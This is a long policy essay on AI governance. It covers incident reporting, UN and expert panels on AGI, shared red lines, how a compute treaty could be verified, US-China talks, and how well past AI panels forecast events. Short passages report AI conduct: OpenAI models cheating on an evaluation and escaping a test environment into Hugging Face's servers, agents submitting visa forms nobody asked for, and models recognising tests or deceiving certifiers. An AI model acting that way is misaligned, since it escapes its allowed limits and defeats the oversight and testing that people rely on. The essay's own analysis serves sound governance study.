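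Whistleblower protection can help bring out information that neither companies nor evaluators reveal. Many existing laws protect employees who report illegal conduct. But a company that released a model without following its own safety policy might not have broken any law, so an employee who reported it could be unprotected. The group suggests that legislators consider protecting people who report risks in good faith more generally, perhaps including contractors.

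For harm that occurs after release, the group proposes an incident-reporting system that would be mandatory for developers and voluntary for the public. It would begin with a short, precise list of harms, so that serious reports aren't lost among trivial ones, and officials would revise the list as they learned. Reports would go to the agencies that understand the relevant field, and those agencies could often respond with powers they already have. Such systems need staff and money. Mandatory reporting of cyber incidents to the federal government, for example, may cost billions of dollars over ten years. They also miss many incidents, since people often fail to report even when the law requires it.

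The group suggests that a developer could be exempted from mandatory incident reporting if it tests a model sufficiently before release and publishes a summary. This seems mistaken, because incident reports are valuable for revealing problems that tests miss. The exemption would remove those reports for models that had passed their tests, including any that passed because they recognised they were being tested.

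Finally, a government has to decide which models or companies its rules cover. The group compares four kinds of threshold:

| What the rule measures | When it is measurable | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the developer | At any time | Small companies can build risky models |
| Computing power or cost of training | Before training, as an estimate | A poor guide to risk |
| Results of risk tests | After training | Depends on trustworthy tests |
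| Number and kind of users | After release | Hard to count for open models |

The group advises against general thresholds based on company size, since firms such as Anthropic and DeepSeek have few employees relative to their influence. It would use computing power only as a quick first filter, if at all. Test results and actual use are closer to what governments care about, but officials learn them later, and user numbers can't help them decide whether a model should be released. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, but regulators can also consider test results or the number of business users, and a scientific panel can alert them to models that these measures miss.

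### Following one incident

The 20 incomplete visa applications that Anthropic's agents submitted to the State Department during testing in 2026 show what each source of information could add. Suppose that rules like California's had applied. (The details below, apart from the basic facts of the incident, are hypothetical.)

Company disclosure would come first. Before the incident, officials might have learned from Anthropic's published safety practices that it tested agents on live websites, and which safeguards should have stopped them from submitting forms. Afterwards, officials would learn that the safeguards had failed, but they would depend on the company to explain why. In this case they could at least compare that explanation with the website's records, which they couldn't do if the agents had used a private company's site.

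An incident report would record in a standard form which model was involved, what tools and permissions it had, when it submitted the first application and when somebody noticed. If the first was in May and nobody noticed until August, officials would know that monitoring had failed for three months. They could also compare reports. If three more developers had reported agents submitting forms on live websites, the cause would probably be a common way of testing agents rather than one company's carelessness, and officials could warn all the developers at once.

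The rules might not require such a report, because twenty incomplete forms do very little damage and may fall outside the short list of harms that the California group recommends starting with. But an agent that submits forms nobody wanted might do something much worse on another website. A reporting system meant to give early warning should probably include near misses like this one, even if that means more reports to read.

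Outside evaluators could then run the agent many times on a sealed copy of the website, changing the agent's instructions and permissions to find out what caused the behaviour and whether the company's fix worked. If the agent misbehaves once in every 1,000 runs, evaluators would need about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A hundred runs without a problem would be consistent with a failure rate of up to about 3%. The agent might recognise the copy as a test and behave better, so the evaluators would also want the logs from the original incident.

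By the end, the government would have a reasonable idea of how often this agent misbehaves, why, and whether the fix works, but it would know much less about the company's next model.

### When asking for evidence becomes an excuse

Tobacco companies supported organisations that called for more studies, which made the science look unsettled and helped to delay regulation. Calls for more research could delay AI regulation too, even if everyone involved is sincere. Each new model makes research on earlier ones look out of date, so opponents of a rule can always say that the evidence concerns an old system. And if models get better at recognising tests, there may never be conclusive evidence of safety or danger. A government that waited for such evidence before acting could go on studying AI until a disaster happened.

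Bommasani and colleagues reply that governments can gather evidence and protect people at the same time. They recommend "evidence-generating policy", and several of their proposals would do both. An incident report can lead other companies to fix the same flaw. Independent tests with public results give a developer a commercial reason to be careful. A company may be less likely to ignore its own safety policy if its employees can safely report violations. These measures are less burdensome than a ban or a licensing system, so they can be worthwhile even if they prevent only a small part of the possible harm. They also provide some of the information that a government would otherwise wait for.

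The reply is convincing for harms that start small and recur, as most software failures do. It is weaker for a sudden disaster, because incident reports can't help much if the first serious incident is irreversible. To prevent such a disaster, officials would have to act on projections, as the group believes they sometimes should. The group cites the Stern Review, a British government study which estimated that climate change could eventually cost at least 5% of global output a year, while reducing emissions would cost about 1%. Nobody has comparable estimates for AI that most experts accept.

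Evidence also has to lead to a decision. The group recognises that companies can disclose a great deal without anything changing, and recommends a concrete plan for using what they disclose. Officials can probably best avoid endless study by stating beforehand which findings would make them act and what they would do. Volvo introduced the modern seat belt in 1959, and the United States took nearly a decade to require belts in new cars. The group thinks society has only a fraction of that time to settle its rules for AI, but none of its eight principles sets a date for a decision.

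## The view that general AI needs international institutions and limits

The case for international institutions starts from the problem that a government would have little control over AI models built elsewhere, even if it could measure every model inside its own borders. Cyberattacks and engineered diseases can cross borders, so a model from a country with no rules can harm people in a country with strict ones. If a developer lost control of a system that could copy itself, the copies probably wouldn't stay in one jurisdiction either.

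The rest of the case is that fear of being overtaken can keep rival states racing even if each would rather slow down. If both think losing control of AI is the bigger concern, each would hold back as long as it could see the other doing so, and reliable information might be enough to end the race. An agreement would also need penalties if both think winning is worth the risk, because each would be tempted to cheat even if the other complied.

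### The UN's Advisory Body

UN Secretary-General António Guterres appointed the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence in October 2023. Its members served in a personal capacity, and their report, the United Nations' *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), reflects a majority consensus. They found hundreds of AI guides and principles already in circulation, but most countries had played no part in the main ones. They looked at seven prominent initiatives outside the UN and found that seven countries belonged to all of them and 118 belonged to none.

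The body made seven recommendations: a scientific panel, a regular policy dialogue between governments, an exchange for technical standards, a network to train officials and researchers, a framework for training data, a small AI office in the UN Secretariat, and a fund for countries with few resources. The fund would collect public and private donations to "put a floor under the AI divide" (quoted in GZERO Media's *The UN unveils plan for AI*).

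None of these bodies could inspect a company or stop a training run. The Advisory Body considered an international agency with such powers but didn't recommend one yet. It preferred light institutions that could adapt as AI changed, and thought states might need a stronger one if the risks became more serious and more concentrated. That was defensible in 2024, when experts disagreed about how serious the risks were. But the body didn't say who would decide when a stronger institution was needed, or on what evidence.

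### The panel convened by former Assembly presidents

The expert panel on AGI that reported in May 2025 went much further, but it had less official standing than its name suggests. Its convener, the Council of Presidents of the UN General Assembly, consists of former presidents of the Assembly and doesn't speak for the UN. *Governance of the transition to AGI*, by the futurist David Wood (dw2, 2025), compares the council to Britain's House of Lords. This overstates the council's standing, because the Lords are part of Parliament, while the council was still asking the Assembly for observer status in April 2025.

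That request appears in a declaration by the council, which the Slovak diplomat Richard Galbavy (2025) forwarded in *Letter dated 22 April 2025 from the Chargé d’affaires a.i*. Fourteen former presidents had met in Bratislava, and they welcomed an interim version of the panel's report in one paragraph of the declaration. Much more of the text dealt with Gaza, Ukraine and the choice of the next secretary-general. The former presidents asked the panel to finish the report, but they didn't endorse its proposals individually and had no power to commit any government to them.

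Jerome Glenn, who runs the Millennium Project, a think tank, chaired the nine-member panel. Its members included Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Xue Lan, who chairs China's national expert committee on AI governance. According to the Millennium Project's *Governance van de overgang naar kunstmatige algemene intelligentie (AGI)*, the Dutch edition of the report, all nine believed AGI could arrive within the decade. The terms of reference required the panel to stress the urgency of the subject, so the report's urgent tone is weak evidence that AGI is close, and the members' reputations and reasons are better evidence.

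Their main reason is about lead times. Companies and governments might build many forms of AGI before 2030, and setting up national and international institutions takes years, so the work has to begin before anyone is sure it's needed. The panel listed six outcomes to prevent:

- a loss of human control that nobody can reverse
- new weapons of mass destruction, including large swarms of autonomous weapons
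- attacks on power, finance, transport and health systems
- a concentration of wealth and power that destabilises countries and the relations between them
- AI that tries to overpower people
- the loss of AGI's benefits, such as better medicine and less poverty

An institution designed to stop one of these risks might do little about another, or even make it worse. Strict licensing, for example, could concentrate power in a few laboratories.

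### What the panel proposed

The panel wanted the General Assembly to hold a special session on AGI. Under the UN Charter, a majority of member states (currently 97 of 193) can call one, so neither the United States nor China could prevent it. But the Assembly's resolutions on such matters don't bind states, and the session would mainly start work on four proposals.

The first is a Global AGI Observatory, which would track research and give governments early warnings. It would draw on existing UN efforts, including the scientific panel. Getting the information would be the hard part. An observatory that relied only on published papers would have roughly the same information as any university. To give a real early warning, it would need member states to share what their laboratories report to them, and a state that believes it is ahead has a strong reason to withhold that information.

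Next is an international system of best practices and certification, which the report barely explains. The paragraph under that heading repeats an earlier passage about the need for governance and doesn't specify what would be certified. Glenn (2026) gives some of the missing detail in *Artificial General Intelligence*, a set of slides for the council. Certifiers would identify good practice in the security, development and use of AGI, and verify that a system was aligned with human values, under control and not deceptive.

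Security is the easiest of these to certify, since an auditor can check who has access to a model's weights and try to steal them. Nobody can yet certify that a model isn't deceptive, because a deceptive model might pass the test. If one certificate covered both, the security audit would make the claim about deception seem more credible than it is, and the certificate might reassure governments too much.

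The third proposal is a framework convention, a treaty that sets general aims and creates institutions but leaves detailed duties to later agreements, called protocols. The panel wanted it to sort AGI into tiers of risk. Lower tiers might need only common standards, while higher ones might need a licence or be confined to research facilities that countries run jointly. Some developments would be forbidden, or would act as tripwires that automatically require a response when reached.

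A protocol is easier to revise than a treaty, which is useful when the technology keeps changing. But states may sign the general part for credit and never agree on the rest. The climate convention of 1992 got its first binding emission targets in the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which took effect only in 2005 and without the United States. The ozone convention did much better. States signed it in 1985 and agreed in 1987 to limit the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. A few companies made most of those chemicals, and substitutes were being developed, so the limits cost relatively little. Advanced AI also depends on a small number of companies, but a state that wants AGI has no harmless substitute.

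Finally, the panel asked for a quick study of whether a UN agency for AGI would be feasible. People often suggest the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as a model, though the panel warned that AGI would be far more complex to govern than nuclear energy. Under the IAEA's system, states declare their nuclear material and inspectors check the declarations. The agency's board can refer a violation to the UN Security Council, but the agency has no power to punish anyone itself. The United States and China, the two countries that matter most for AGI, can each veto action by the Security Council, so an AGI agency on the same pattern could not enforce its rules against either of them.

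### The chair's update in 2026

A year later, Glenn divided AGI into three stages. Early AGI equals or surpasses people at a range of cognitive tasks. Glenn noted that some people say AGI in this sense already exists, whereas the original report had treated AGI as something still to come. Mid AGI, perhaps two to five years away, could rewrite its own code and keep improving itself. Later AGI would become a superintelligence beyond human control. Treaty drafters could use these stages to specify which kind of AGI they meant.

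The slides also quote Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel, as disappointed that it had no working group on AGI. Most members were much more worried about present harms, inequality and human rights, and both industry-affiliated members and ordinary academics resisted including more hypothetical dangers. He expected the panel to mention deception by AI but not the loss of control that might follow. The panel's report, published two months later, did include some of this concern, warning that nobody can guarantee that agents will follow instructions. But Bengio's account is direct evidence that seeking consensus can exclude an extreme outcome even when a co-chair wants to include it.

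Glenn's suggested next steps include a working group on AGI, a "Committee of the Willing" to study a UN agency, and a draft treaty led by another panel member, José Jaime Villalobos of the Future of Life Institute. He also suggested that the Inter-Parliamentary Union, an organisation of national parliaments, could write a model law for licensing AGI. Each country could pass it without waiting for a treaty. The law would be most useful where legislators want to act but lack expertise, and would do little about countries that didn't pass it.

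### Red lines that Chinese and Western scientists share

The AGI panel cites an earlier agreement about what AI must never do. Since 2023 a private series of meetings, the International Dialogues on AI Safety, has brought together senior scientists and policy experts from China and the West. In Beijing in March 2024 they agreed on five red lines. No AI system should:

- be able to copy or improve itself without people's explicit approval and help
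- act to increase its own power and influence unduly
- substantially help anyone to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the conventions on biological and chemical weapons
- be able to carry out, on its own, cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm
- be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross the other lines

Bengio, Russell and Xue all signed, so three of the AGI panel's nine members had already backed limits of this kind. The agreement still matters because it shows that experts on both sides of the rivalry find the dangers credible. Some of the Chinese participants advise their government, but none of the participants could bind a government, and the scientists' shared fears are still far from becoming shared policy.

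The lines also vary in precision. The word "unduly" leaves nearly everything open to interpretation. The line on cyberattacks is clearer, and AI may already be close to it. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, report that experts at a July meeting discussed a breach of internal datasets and credentials at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during OpenAI's tests of prerelease models. Whether that crossed the line depends on what counts as serious harm and how much the models did without instructions, and no institution is responsible for deciding.

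At a later meeting in Venice, in September 2024, participants asked states to agree on emergency preparations and to fund research on verification. These requests are probably more useful than the red lines, since a limit does little if nobody can tell whether states are observing it.

### Whether anyone could check

To verify an AI treaty, inspectors would have to find the places where a state could train a dangerous model and then determine what was happening inside them.

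Training sites are fairly easy to find as long as training needs a lot of hardware. Suppose a treaty restricted training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations. A chip like Nvidia's H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and might achieve 40% of that in practice. In 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, it would do about 3.5 × 10²¹ operations. A run at the treaty's threshold would need roughly 29,000 chips. At about 1.4 kilowatts each, including cooling, they would draw 40 megawatts, as much as some 30,000 American homes. A state would have trouble hiding a building like that from satellites and from foreign intelligence services that watch its electricity grid.

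Better training methods would undo this. If developers could get the same capabilities with ten times less computing, the project would need 2,900 chips and 4 megawatts, the scale of an unremarkable data centre. With a hundred times less, it would need about 290 chips, which would fit in a large server room. A treaty could lower its threshold as methods improved, but it would then cover more and more ordinary businesses.

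Once inside a declared site, inspectors would probably catch even a small violation by checking a random sample of chips. If a state secretly used 3% of its declared chips for a forbidden run and inspectors examined 100 at random, the chance of picking at least one of those used in the run would be 1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 95%, however many chips the state had. Inspectors would still need a way to tell what each chip had been doing. The computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023 that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training. The developer would keep a record of the run, and inspectors could repeat short stretches of it to see whether the snapshots matched.

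Undeclared chips are the weak point. Inspectors could estimate a country's stock from factory and sales records, which is easier when a few companies make all the best chips. American policy may be making this harder. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says Chinese buyers have ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips as China tries to develop its own, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Bessent thinks China is many years behind, but chips made in Chinese factories would appear only in Chinese records. Export controls may slow China down now while making a later agreement harder to check.

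Verifying how a model behaves is even harder, for the same reasons that certification is hard. A treaty would probably work better if it limited things inspectors can count, such as chips and large data centres, and left deception and power-seeking to research.

### Geneva and the two AI powers

The policy dialogue that the Advisory Body recommended met for the first time in Geneva on July 6 and 7, 2026. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000 participants, including over 60 ministers and delegations from 163 countries. The United States sent a White House science adviser, Katie Strickland, who emphasised economic growth and AI adoption.

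Before the dialogue, organisers received over 1,500 written submissions. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to put building their own capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. Many governments evidently worry more about missing out on AI than about losing control of it, so anyone who wants them to accept limits will have to offer something in return. The nuclear non-proliferation treaty promised countries without nuclear weapons access to peaceful nuclear technology, and the AGI panel's convention would similarly promise countries a fair share of AGI's benefits.

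The countries negotiating also control very different amounts of the technology. The United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China has about 15%. An agreement between the two would cover most of this hardware, and very little would be covered without them. But a two-country agreement would leave out the 118 countries that the Advisory Body was worried about, whose people would also face the risks.

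China presents itself as a supporter of international governance. In July, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish its World AI Cooperation Organization, which offers countries help with developing AI domestically. Participants in the meeting that Tanner and colleagues describe noted that there were no Western signatories and few African ones, and thought the organisation was more about optics than clear commitments. They disagreed about whether Chinese officials would take catastrophic risks seriously before seeing evidence of AGI. They also doubted that the UN General Assembly would achieve much unless the United States and China first cooperated on specific problems, such as how to respond when someone misuses an open-weight model.

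### The talks of autumn 2026

In May 2026 President Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. On September 20, Bessent proposed a system for the two countries to alert each other to AI incidents. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the proposal kept chip export controls out of the discussion. This was probably sensible, since a dispute over chips could easily have prevented agreement on the rest.

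Later that week, at a summit in Washington, the two presidents agreed on a dialogue about AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that nobody has explained which incidents would call for using the channel or what each side would have to disclose.

Even so, the channel could be valuable in an emergency. Suppose an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese power company during a test that went wrong. Chinese officials would see what looked like an attack from the United States and might retaliate. American officials could quickly call to explain that it was an accident and how to stop the agents. This would work only if the company had told the American officials what happened and the Chinese officials believed them. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026),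 in *Before the first AI crisis*, want the two governments to talk regularly before an emergency occurs.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a person involved. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the agreement doesn't appear in any written statement from the talks. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that the governments haven't said what counts as a major operation, how much a person must do to be "involved", or how either side would check. Because "involved" is undefined, an officer who approved 500 targets in a minute might satisfy the wording.

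The next day Trump announced that the two countries would create "joint guardrails" for AI, but gave no details, according to WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). At a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders that same week, he had said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation". He may see no contradiction, because a deal between two presidents, unlike a UN agency, leaves each in charge of his own companies. The Chinese news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), said Xi wanted the two countries to keep AI under human control. Both leaders have now accepted that goal in public, which is more than most observers would have predicted a year earlier, but neither has accepted a limit on what his country may build.

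### The nuclear comparison

Supporters of international limits answer most of these doubts by pointing to nuclear weapons. In the Club of Rome's *Urgency of creating governance of Artificial General Intelligence*, Glenn recalls that many people during the Cold War thought a nuclear world war was inevitable. A shared fear of an uncontrolled arms race led the rivals to make agreements, and Glenn thinks fear of an AGI race should lead to agreements too.

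History supports part of this view. The United States and the Soviet Union distrusted each other at least as much as the United States and China do now, and they still agreed on limits that both mostly kept. But the agreements came late. The IAEA dates from 1957, 12 years after Hiroshima, and the non-proliferation treaty took effect in 1970. The arms race continued, and the world's stock of warheads didn't peak until the mid-1980s. The UN has moved faster on AI, but still slowly. The Advisory Body recommended a dialogue in September 2024, and the General Assembly created it the following August. The dialogue, which has no power to bind anyone, first met nearly 22 months after the recommendation.

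Nuclear weapons were also easier to control. They need uranium or plutonium, which is hard to produce and gives off radiation that inspectors can detect. Nobody can copy a bomb the way they can copy a model's weights. Governments owned the weapons, while private companies build the best AI and sell it to hundreds of millions of customers. Leaders had also seen what a nuclear weapon does to a city. No comparable event has shown them what losing control of AI would mean, and the panel says such an event might be irreversible.

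Glenn's comparison is more helpful as a guide to where to start. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 frightened both sides, and within a year they had a hotline and a treaty against most nuclear tests. The first agreement to limit long-range missiles, in 1972, limited silos and submarine launch tubes because satellites could see them. It didn't limit the number of warheads on each missile, and both sides then added a great many. The incident channel between Washington and Beijing resembles the hotline. A limit on very large data centres would resemble the 1972 agreement and have a similar gap, since developers could keep making better use of the chips they were allowed.

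## How well past panels foresaw events and what became of their advice

A panel can help governments prepare for advanced AI only if experts can see roughly what is coming and governments act on their advice in time. Panels have published forecasts about AI since 2009, and some are now old enough to check. The panels mostly expected general-purpose AI too late and driverless cars too early. Governments acted on some of the panels' advice within a year, usually when legislators were already looking for something to pass.

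### What the panels expected and what happened

In August 2009 Horvitz and Selman, who chaired the AAAI panel, wrote that AI researchers openly called progress "somewhat disappointing in its pace". Within about five years, Selman was reporting that "a good fraction" of AI researchers now thought progress was accelerating dramatically.

The main reason was that neural networks had become able to recognise images and speech. For decades, researchers had written planning and reasoning programs that relied on something else to supply a description of the world. Nothing did so reliably, and even Stanley, a robot car from 2005, drove around "blind", as Selman put it. Researchers could now connect neural networks to this older work. The lack of perception had held back many methods, so several became more useful at about the same time. A panel that judged each method by its own recent progress would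 not have foreseen this.

The 2009 panel's warning about malware that would study its victims and then act in secret was much more accurate. Infobae's *Stanford midió cinco años de inteligencia artificial* (2026) reports that the FBI put American losses from online scams and other internet crime at almost $21 billion in 2025, up 26% from the year before. The third AI100 panel, which reported in November 2026, blames AI for much of the rise.

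The 2009 forecast was incomplete in one respect, because the panel expected people, organisations or hostile governments to direct the attacks. In July 2026, two OpenAI models that were trying to cheat on an evaluation got out of a test environment and entered Hugging Face's servers without anyone telling them to.

In 2016 the first panel of the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) wrote that "autonomous transportation will soon be commonplace", and it expected traffic jams to become obsolete. The next panel's report, *Gathering Strength, Gathering Storms* (2021), said that the predicted rapid progress had "failed to materialize", although driverless vehicles had begun operating in a few places. By April 2025 Waymo and Baidu's Apollo Go were giving tens of thousands of rides a week, according to Campus Technology's *Stanford 2025 AI Index Reveals Surge in Adoption, Investment,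 and Global Impact* (2025). Even so, these services haven't reorganised the typical North American city.

The 2016 panel made the opposite mistake about software. It wrote that AI does not deliver a life-changing product "as a bolt from the blue" and instead improves continually. ChatGPT came out six years later. The panel was partly right, because the models behind ChatGPT had been improving for years, but most of the public became aware of them suddenly, when it was released.

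It also named taxi and truck drivers as workers whom AI was poised to replace, but the early signs of trouble are among programmers and customer-service staff. Infobae reports a Stanford estimate that, by June 2026, employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in jobs like these was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment among people their age in jobs less exposed to AI. A study by Anthropic found slower hiring of young people but no extra unemployment, and a Danish study found no effect on earnings or hours.

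The 2021 panel was right that the field was then "still far from producing fully general AI systems". But the panel also expected AI to remain very far from human abilities unless it was more closely connected to the physical world. ChatGPT, which had learned mostly from text, appeared 14 months later. Michael Wooldridge, who chaired the 2026 panel, says general-purpose tools have since gone from speculation to "an everyday reality" (quoted in Constantin 2026, *Stanford AI100 report*).

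The National Security Commission on AI warned in 2021 that China might "surpass the United States as the world's AI leader within a decade". Halfway through that decade, the warning looks fairly accurate on model performance. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* reports that American and Chinese models had traded first place several times since early 2025, and that the best American model led by only 2.7% in March 2026. The warning looks less accurate on investment, since private AI investment in 2024 was $109.1 billion in the United States and $9.3 billion in China. It is also hard to score because the commission wanted to prevent what it predicted, so its supporters can credit its advice if the United States is still ahead in 2031.

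### Which mistakes were avoidable

The 2009 panel's view of the pace of AI progress was wrong but mostly reasonable given the evidence at the time. Selman says that researchers had not predicted the success of deep learning (the use of neural networks with many layers). Its core ideas dated from the mid-1980s but needed several orders of magnitude more data and computing power, and many researchers had moved on to other methods. However, the roboticist Hans Moravec had argued that progress in AI depended mainly on faster hardware, and hardware was clearly getting faster. The panel could reasonably have doubted his argument, but it couldn't rule it out.

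The forecast about driverless cars is harder to excuse because the panel was cautious about hospitals and home robots but not about driverless cars. The same 2016 report observed that medical AI had been slow to move from the laboratory to the clinic, and that reliable hardware was difficult to build.

The 2021 panel had some evidence against its view. It described the transformer, the neural-network design behind current language models, as the "go-to approach" for processing language. OpenAI researchers had shown in 2020 that such models improved predictably as developers trained them with more data and computing power. The panel did not foresee how far this improvement would go. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Goes Mainstream* (2026), Wooldridge asked in his talk on the new report why the field's insiders had underestimated it. One excuse is that the 2020 results let researchers predict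 how well a model would guess the next word, but nobody knew which practical abilities would come with better guesses.

*Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016) contains the best treatment of uncertainty from this period. It drew on discussions at a 2015 conference that followed up the AAAI panel's work. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark declined to give a date for AI surpassing people at most cognitive tasks, but wrote that few researchers would say "with great confidence" that the chance of it happening was negligible. As a caution, they cited the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who called nuclear energy "moonshine" in 1933, less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction.

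A forecast this vague is hard to get wrong, but it was precise enough for deciding whether to spend a modest amount on AI safety research. Russell and colleagues compared this spending to home insurance, which is worth buying even if a fire is unlikely.

Panels aren't unusually bad at forecasting AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of progress. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best record of predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it by less, and the heads of AI companies slightly overestimated it. Governments should therefore be more willing to listen to the companies about timing, though companies also have a commercial interest in making their products sound important.

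By contrast, the median one-year forecast in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* was about right on two benchmarks and fairly close on two more. The exception was Cybench, a test of hacking skill, where the forecast was 20 percentage points too low. Some forecasters hadn't extended the existing trend, and many thought companies would be reluctant to publish high scores. So even people who knew AI would be useful for hacking, as the 2009 panel did, could be surprised by how soon it happened.

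Benchmarks may also exaggerate what AI can do at work. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites OpenAI's data on its own research tasks. The length of task that its agents completed 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than popular extrapolations implied. If Naam is right, forecasters have underestimated how fast test scores would rise, and some have overestimated how fast AI would become useful at work. The panels' forecasts show roughly the same pattern. Governments should therefore probably expect job losses later than their experts forecast, and cyberattacks sooner.

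### How much of the advice governments adopted

Three panels produced advice that a legislature or the UN General Assembly acted on quickly enough to measure.

| Panel | From mandate to final report | From final report to action | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Security Commission on AI | 31 months (August 2018 to March 2021) | Action came 2 months before the report | Defence act containing 19 recommendations |
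| UN High-level Advisory Body on AI | 11 months (October 2023 to September 2024) | 11 months | Resolution creating a scientific panel and a dialogue |
| California working group | 9 months (September 2024 to June 2025) | 3 months | Senate Bill 53 |

The national security commission influenced the law quickly, although it was slow to report. Its mandate called for a report within six months, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Defense Authorization Act Creates New “Commission on AI”* (2018), but the commission only started work in 2019. It published recommendations as it went. *This Group Pushed More AI in US Security* (Simonite, 2021) reports that the commission counted 19 of them in the defence bill that Congress passed in December 2020. President Trump vetoed the bill for unrelated reasons, and Congress overrode the veto on January 1, 2021.

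The 19 recommendations are less impressive in content than in number. One changed whom the head of the Pentagon's AI centre reported to, and another used an existing exchange programme to bring in staff from technology companies. According to The Batch's *U.S. AI Strategy In Gear* (2021), others covered training for human-resources departments and testing recruits' aptitude for computational thinking. These may well have been useful, but they are much more modest than the commission's plans to remake research funding and immigration. Its executive director, Ylli Bajraktari, similarly distinguished in Defense Daily between "low-hanging fruit" that staff could help get adopted within six months and "big moves" that would depend on the White House and Congress.

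The count also stops in 2021, because the commission closed that October. But the next defence act requires the secretary of defence to brief Congress at least once a year on progress with the recommendations and the money spent on each activity, according to AGORA's summary, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2022, Section 247*.

California moved fastest. State senator Scott Wiener had already introduced Senate Bill 53 when the working group published its final report, and the following month he added several of the group's ideas to the bill. Governor Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, a year after vetoing Wiener's previous bill. Large developers must now publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which also takes reports from the public. The law protects some employees who report serious risks.

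The bill didn't adopt all of the working group's advice. It gives outside researchers no safe harbour and doesn't require third-party evaluation. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and puts the heaviest duties on companies with revenue above $500 million, although the working group had advised against general thresholds based on company size and thought computing power should be at most a first filter. Legislators probably chose these thresholds because a company can know both numbers in advance.

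The UN acted on the two recommendations that mainly required governments to hold meetings and read reports. According to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), a single resolution in August 2025 created both the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue. It didn't create the proposed fund for countries with few resources, and that fund would have needed donors. The scientific panel published its first assessment in July 2026, 33 months after the Secretary-General appointed the advisers who proposed it. If the length of the tasks AI agents can do doubles every seven months, it grew about 26-fold in that time.

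Other advice has produced no results so far. The first AI100 panel asked governments in 2016 to remove the legal obstacles to outside research on AI systems, and California's group was still asking for this nine years later. Within a year, the commission that proposed a Manhattan Project for AGI no longer listed it among its public recommendations. The UN-linked panel on AGI wanted a special session of the General Assembly, but a year after its report, its chair was still looking for volunteers to study a possible agency.

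The 2009 panel did not lead to any law, but it did lead to AI100, which produced the annual AI Index. An annual index may be more useful to governments than AI100 itself. AI100 published its second report 14 months before ChatGPT and its third almost four years after, so it had no new assessment while governments were deciding how to respond. The 2026 panel seems aware of the problem, and warns that its report "will be out of date by the time you read it".

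### Why some advice succeeds

Ready-made text helps a great deal in getting advice adopted. The national security commission gave legislators draft bills to copy and the White House draft executive orders. In California, Wiener already had a bill moving through the legislature. By contrast, the proposal for an AGI programme had no budget or deadline.

A draft also needs to be attached to a bill that will pass. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) explains that the annual defence act is one of the few bills Congress treats as compulsory, and the latest one contains nearly two dozen provisions on AI. *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling* (Kraus, 2026) finds that most successful federal lawmaking on AI since ChatGPT's release has come through this act. That gives an advantage to advice about the armed forces, because equally good ideas about privacy or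 jobs have no comparable bill to be attached to.

Well-connected members help too. Members of Congress chose 12 of the commission's 15 members, and the chairman of the House Armed Services Committee appointed Eric Schmidt, according to Newsio (2022). That committee helps write the defence act and held a hearing on the commission's recommendations.

A crisis isn't necessary for a government to act on a panel's advice, since none of the three panels in the table had a disaster behind it, but a crisis can speed things up. Congress approved about $52 billion for American chip manufacturing in July 2022, as the commission had urged, after a pandemic shortage of chips had stopped production at car factories. The fastest example, from outside AI, is the Patriot Act, which Congress passed within 45 days of the attacks of September 11, 2001, and which included surveillance powers that officials had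 wanted for years. A government in a hurry tends to adopt whatever proposals are already written, which may not be the best available.

Three panels are too few to say which of these conditions matters most, especially as the national security commission had nearly all of them.

### Panels that agree with their conveners

Uptake may overstate a panel's influence, since governments can appoint people who already agree with them and then adopt policies they would have adopted anyway. If Congress would have enacted 15 of those 19 recommendations without the commission, the commission was responsible for only four.

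Congress asked the commission how to make the United States more competitive in AI, which assumed that competing was the best way to make the country safe. Several commissioners also worked for companies that sell to the Pentagon. Meredith Whittaker, then at the AI Now Institute, called the commission "extraordinarily conflicted" in Simonite's article. Ben Winters, of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, noted that it had not recommended a comprehensive privacy law or concrete rights for people harmed by AI. Bajraktari replied that most commissioners came from outside the technology industry and that the commission had consulted hundreds of companies and academics.

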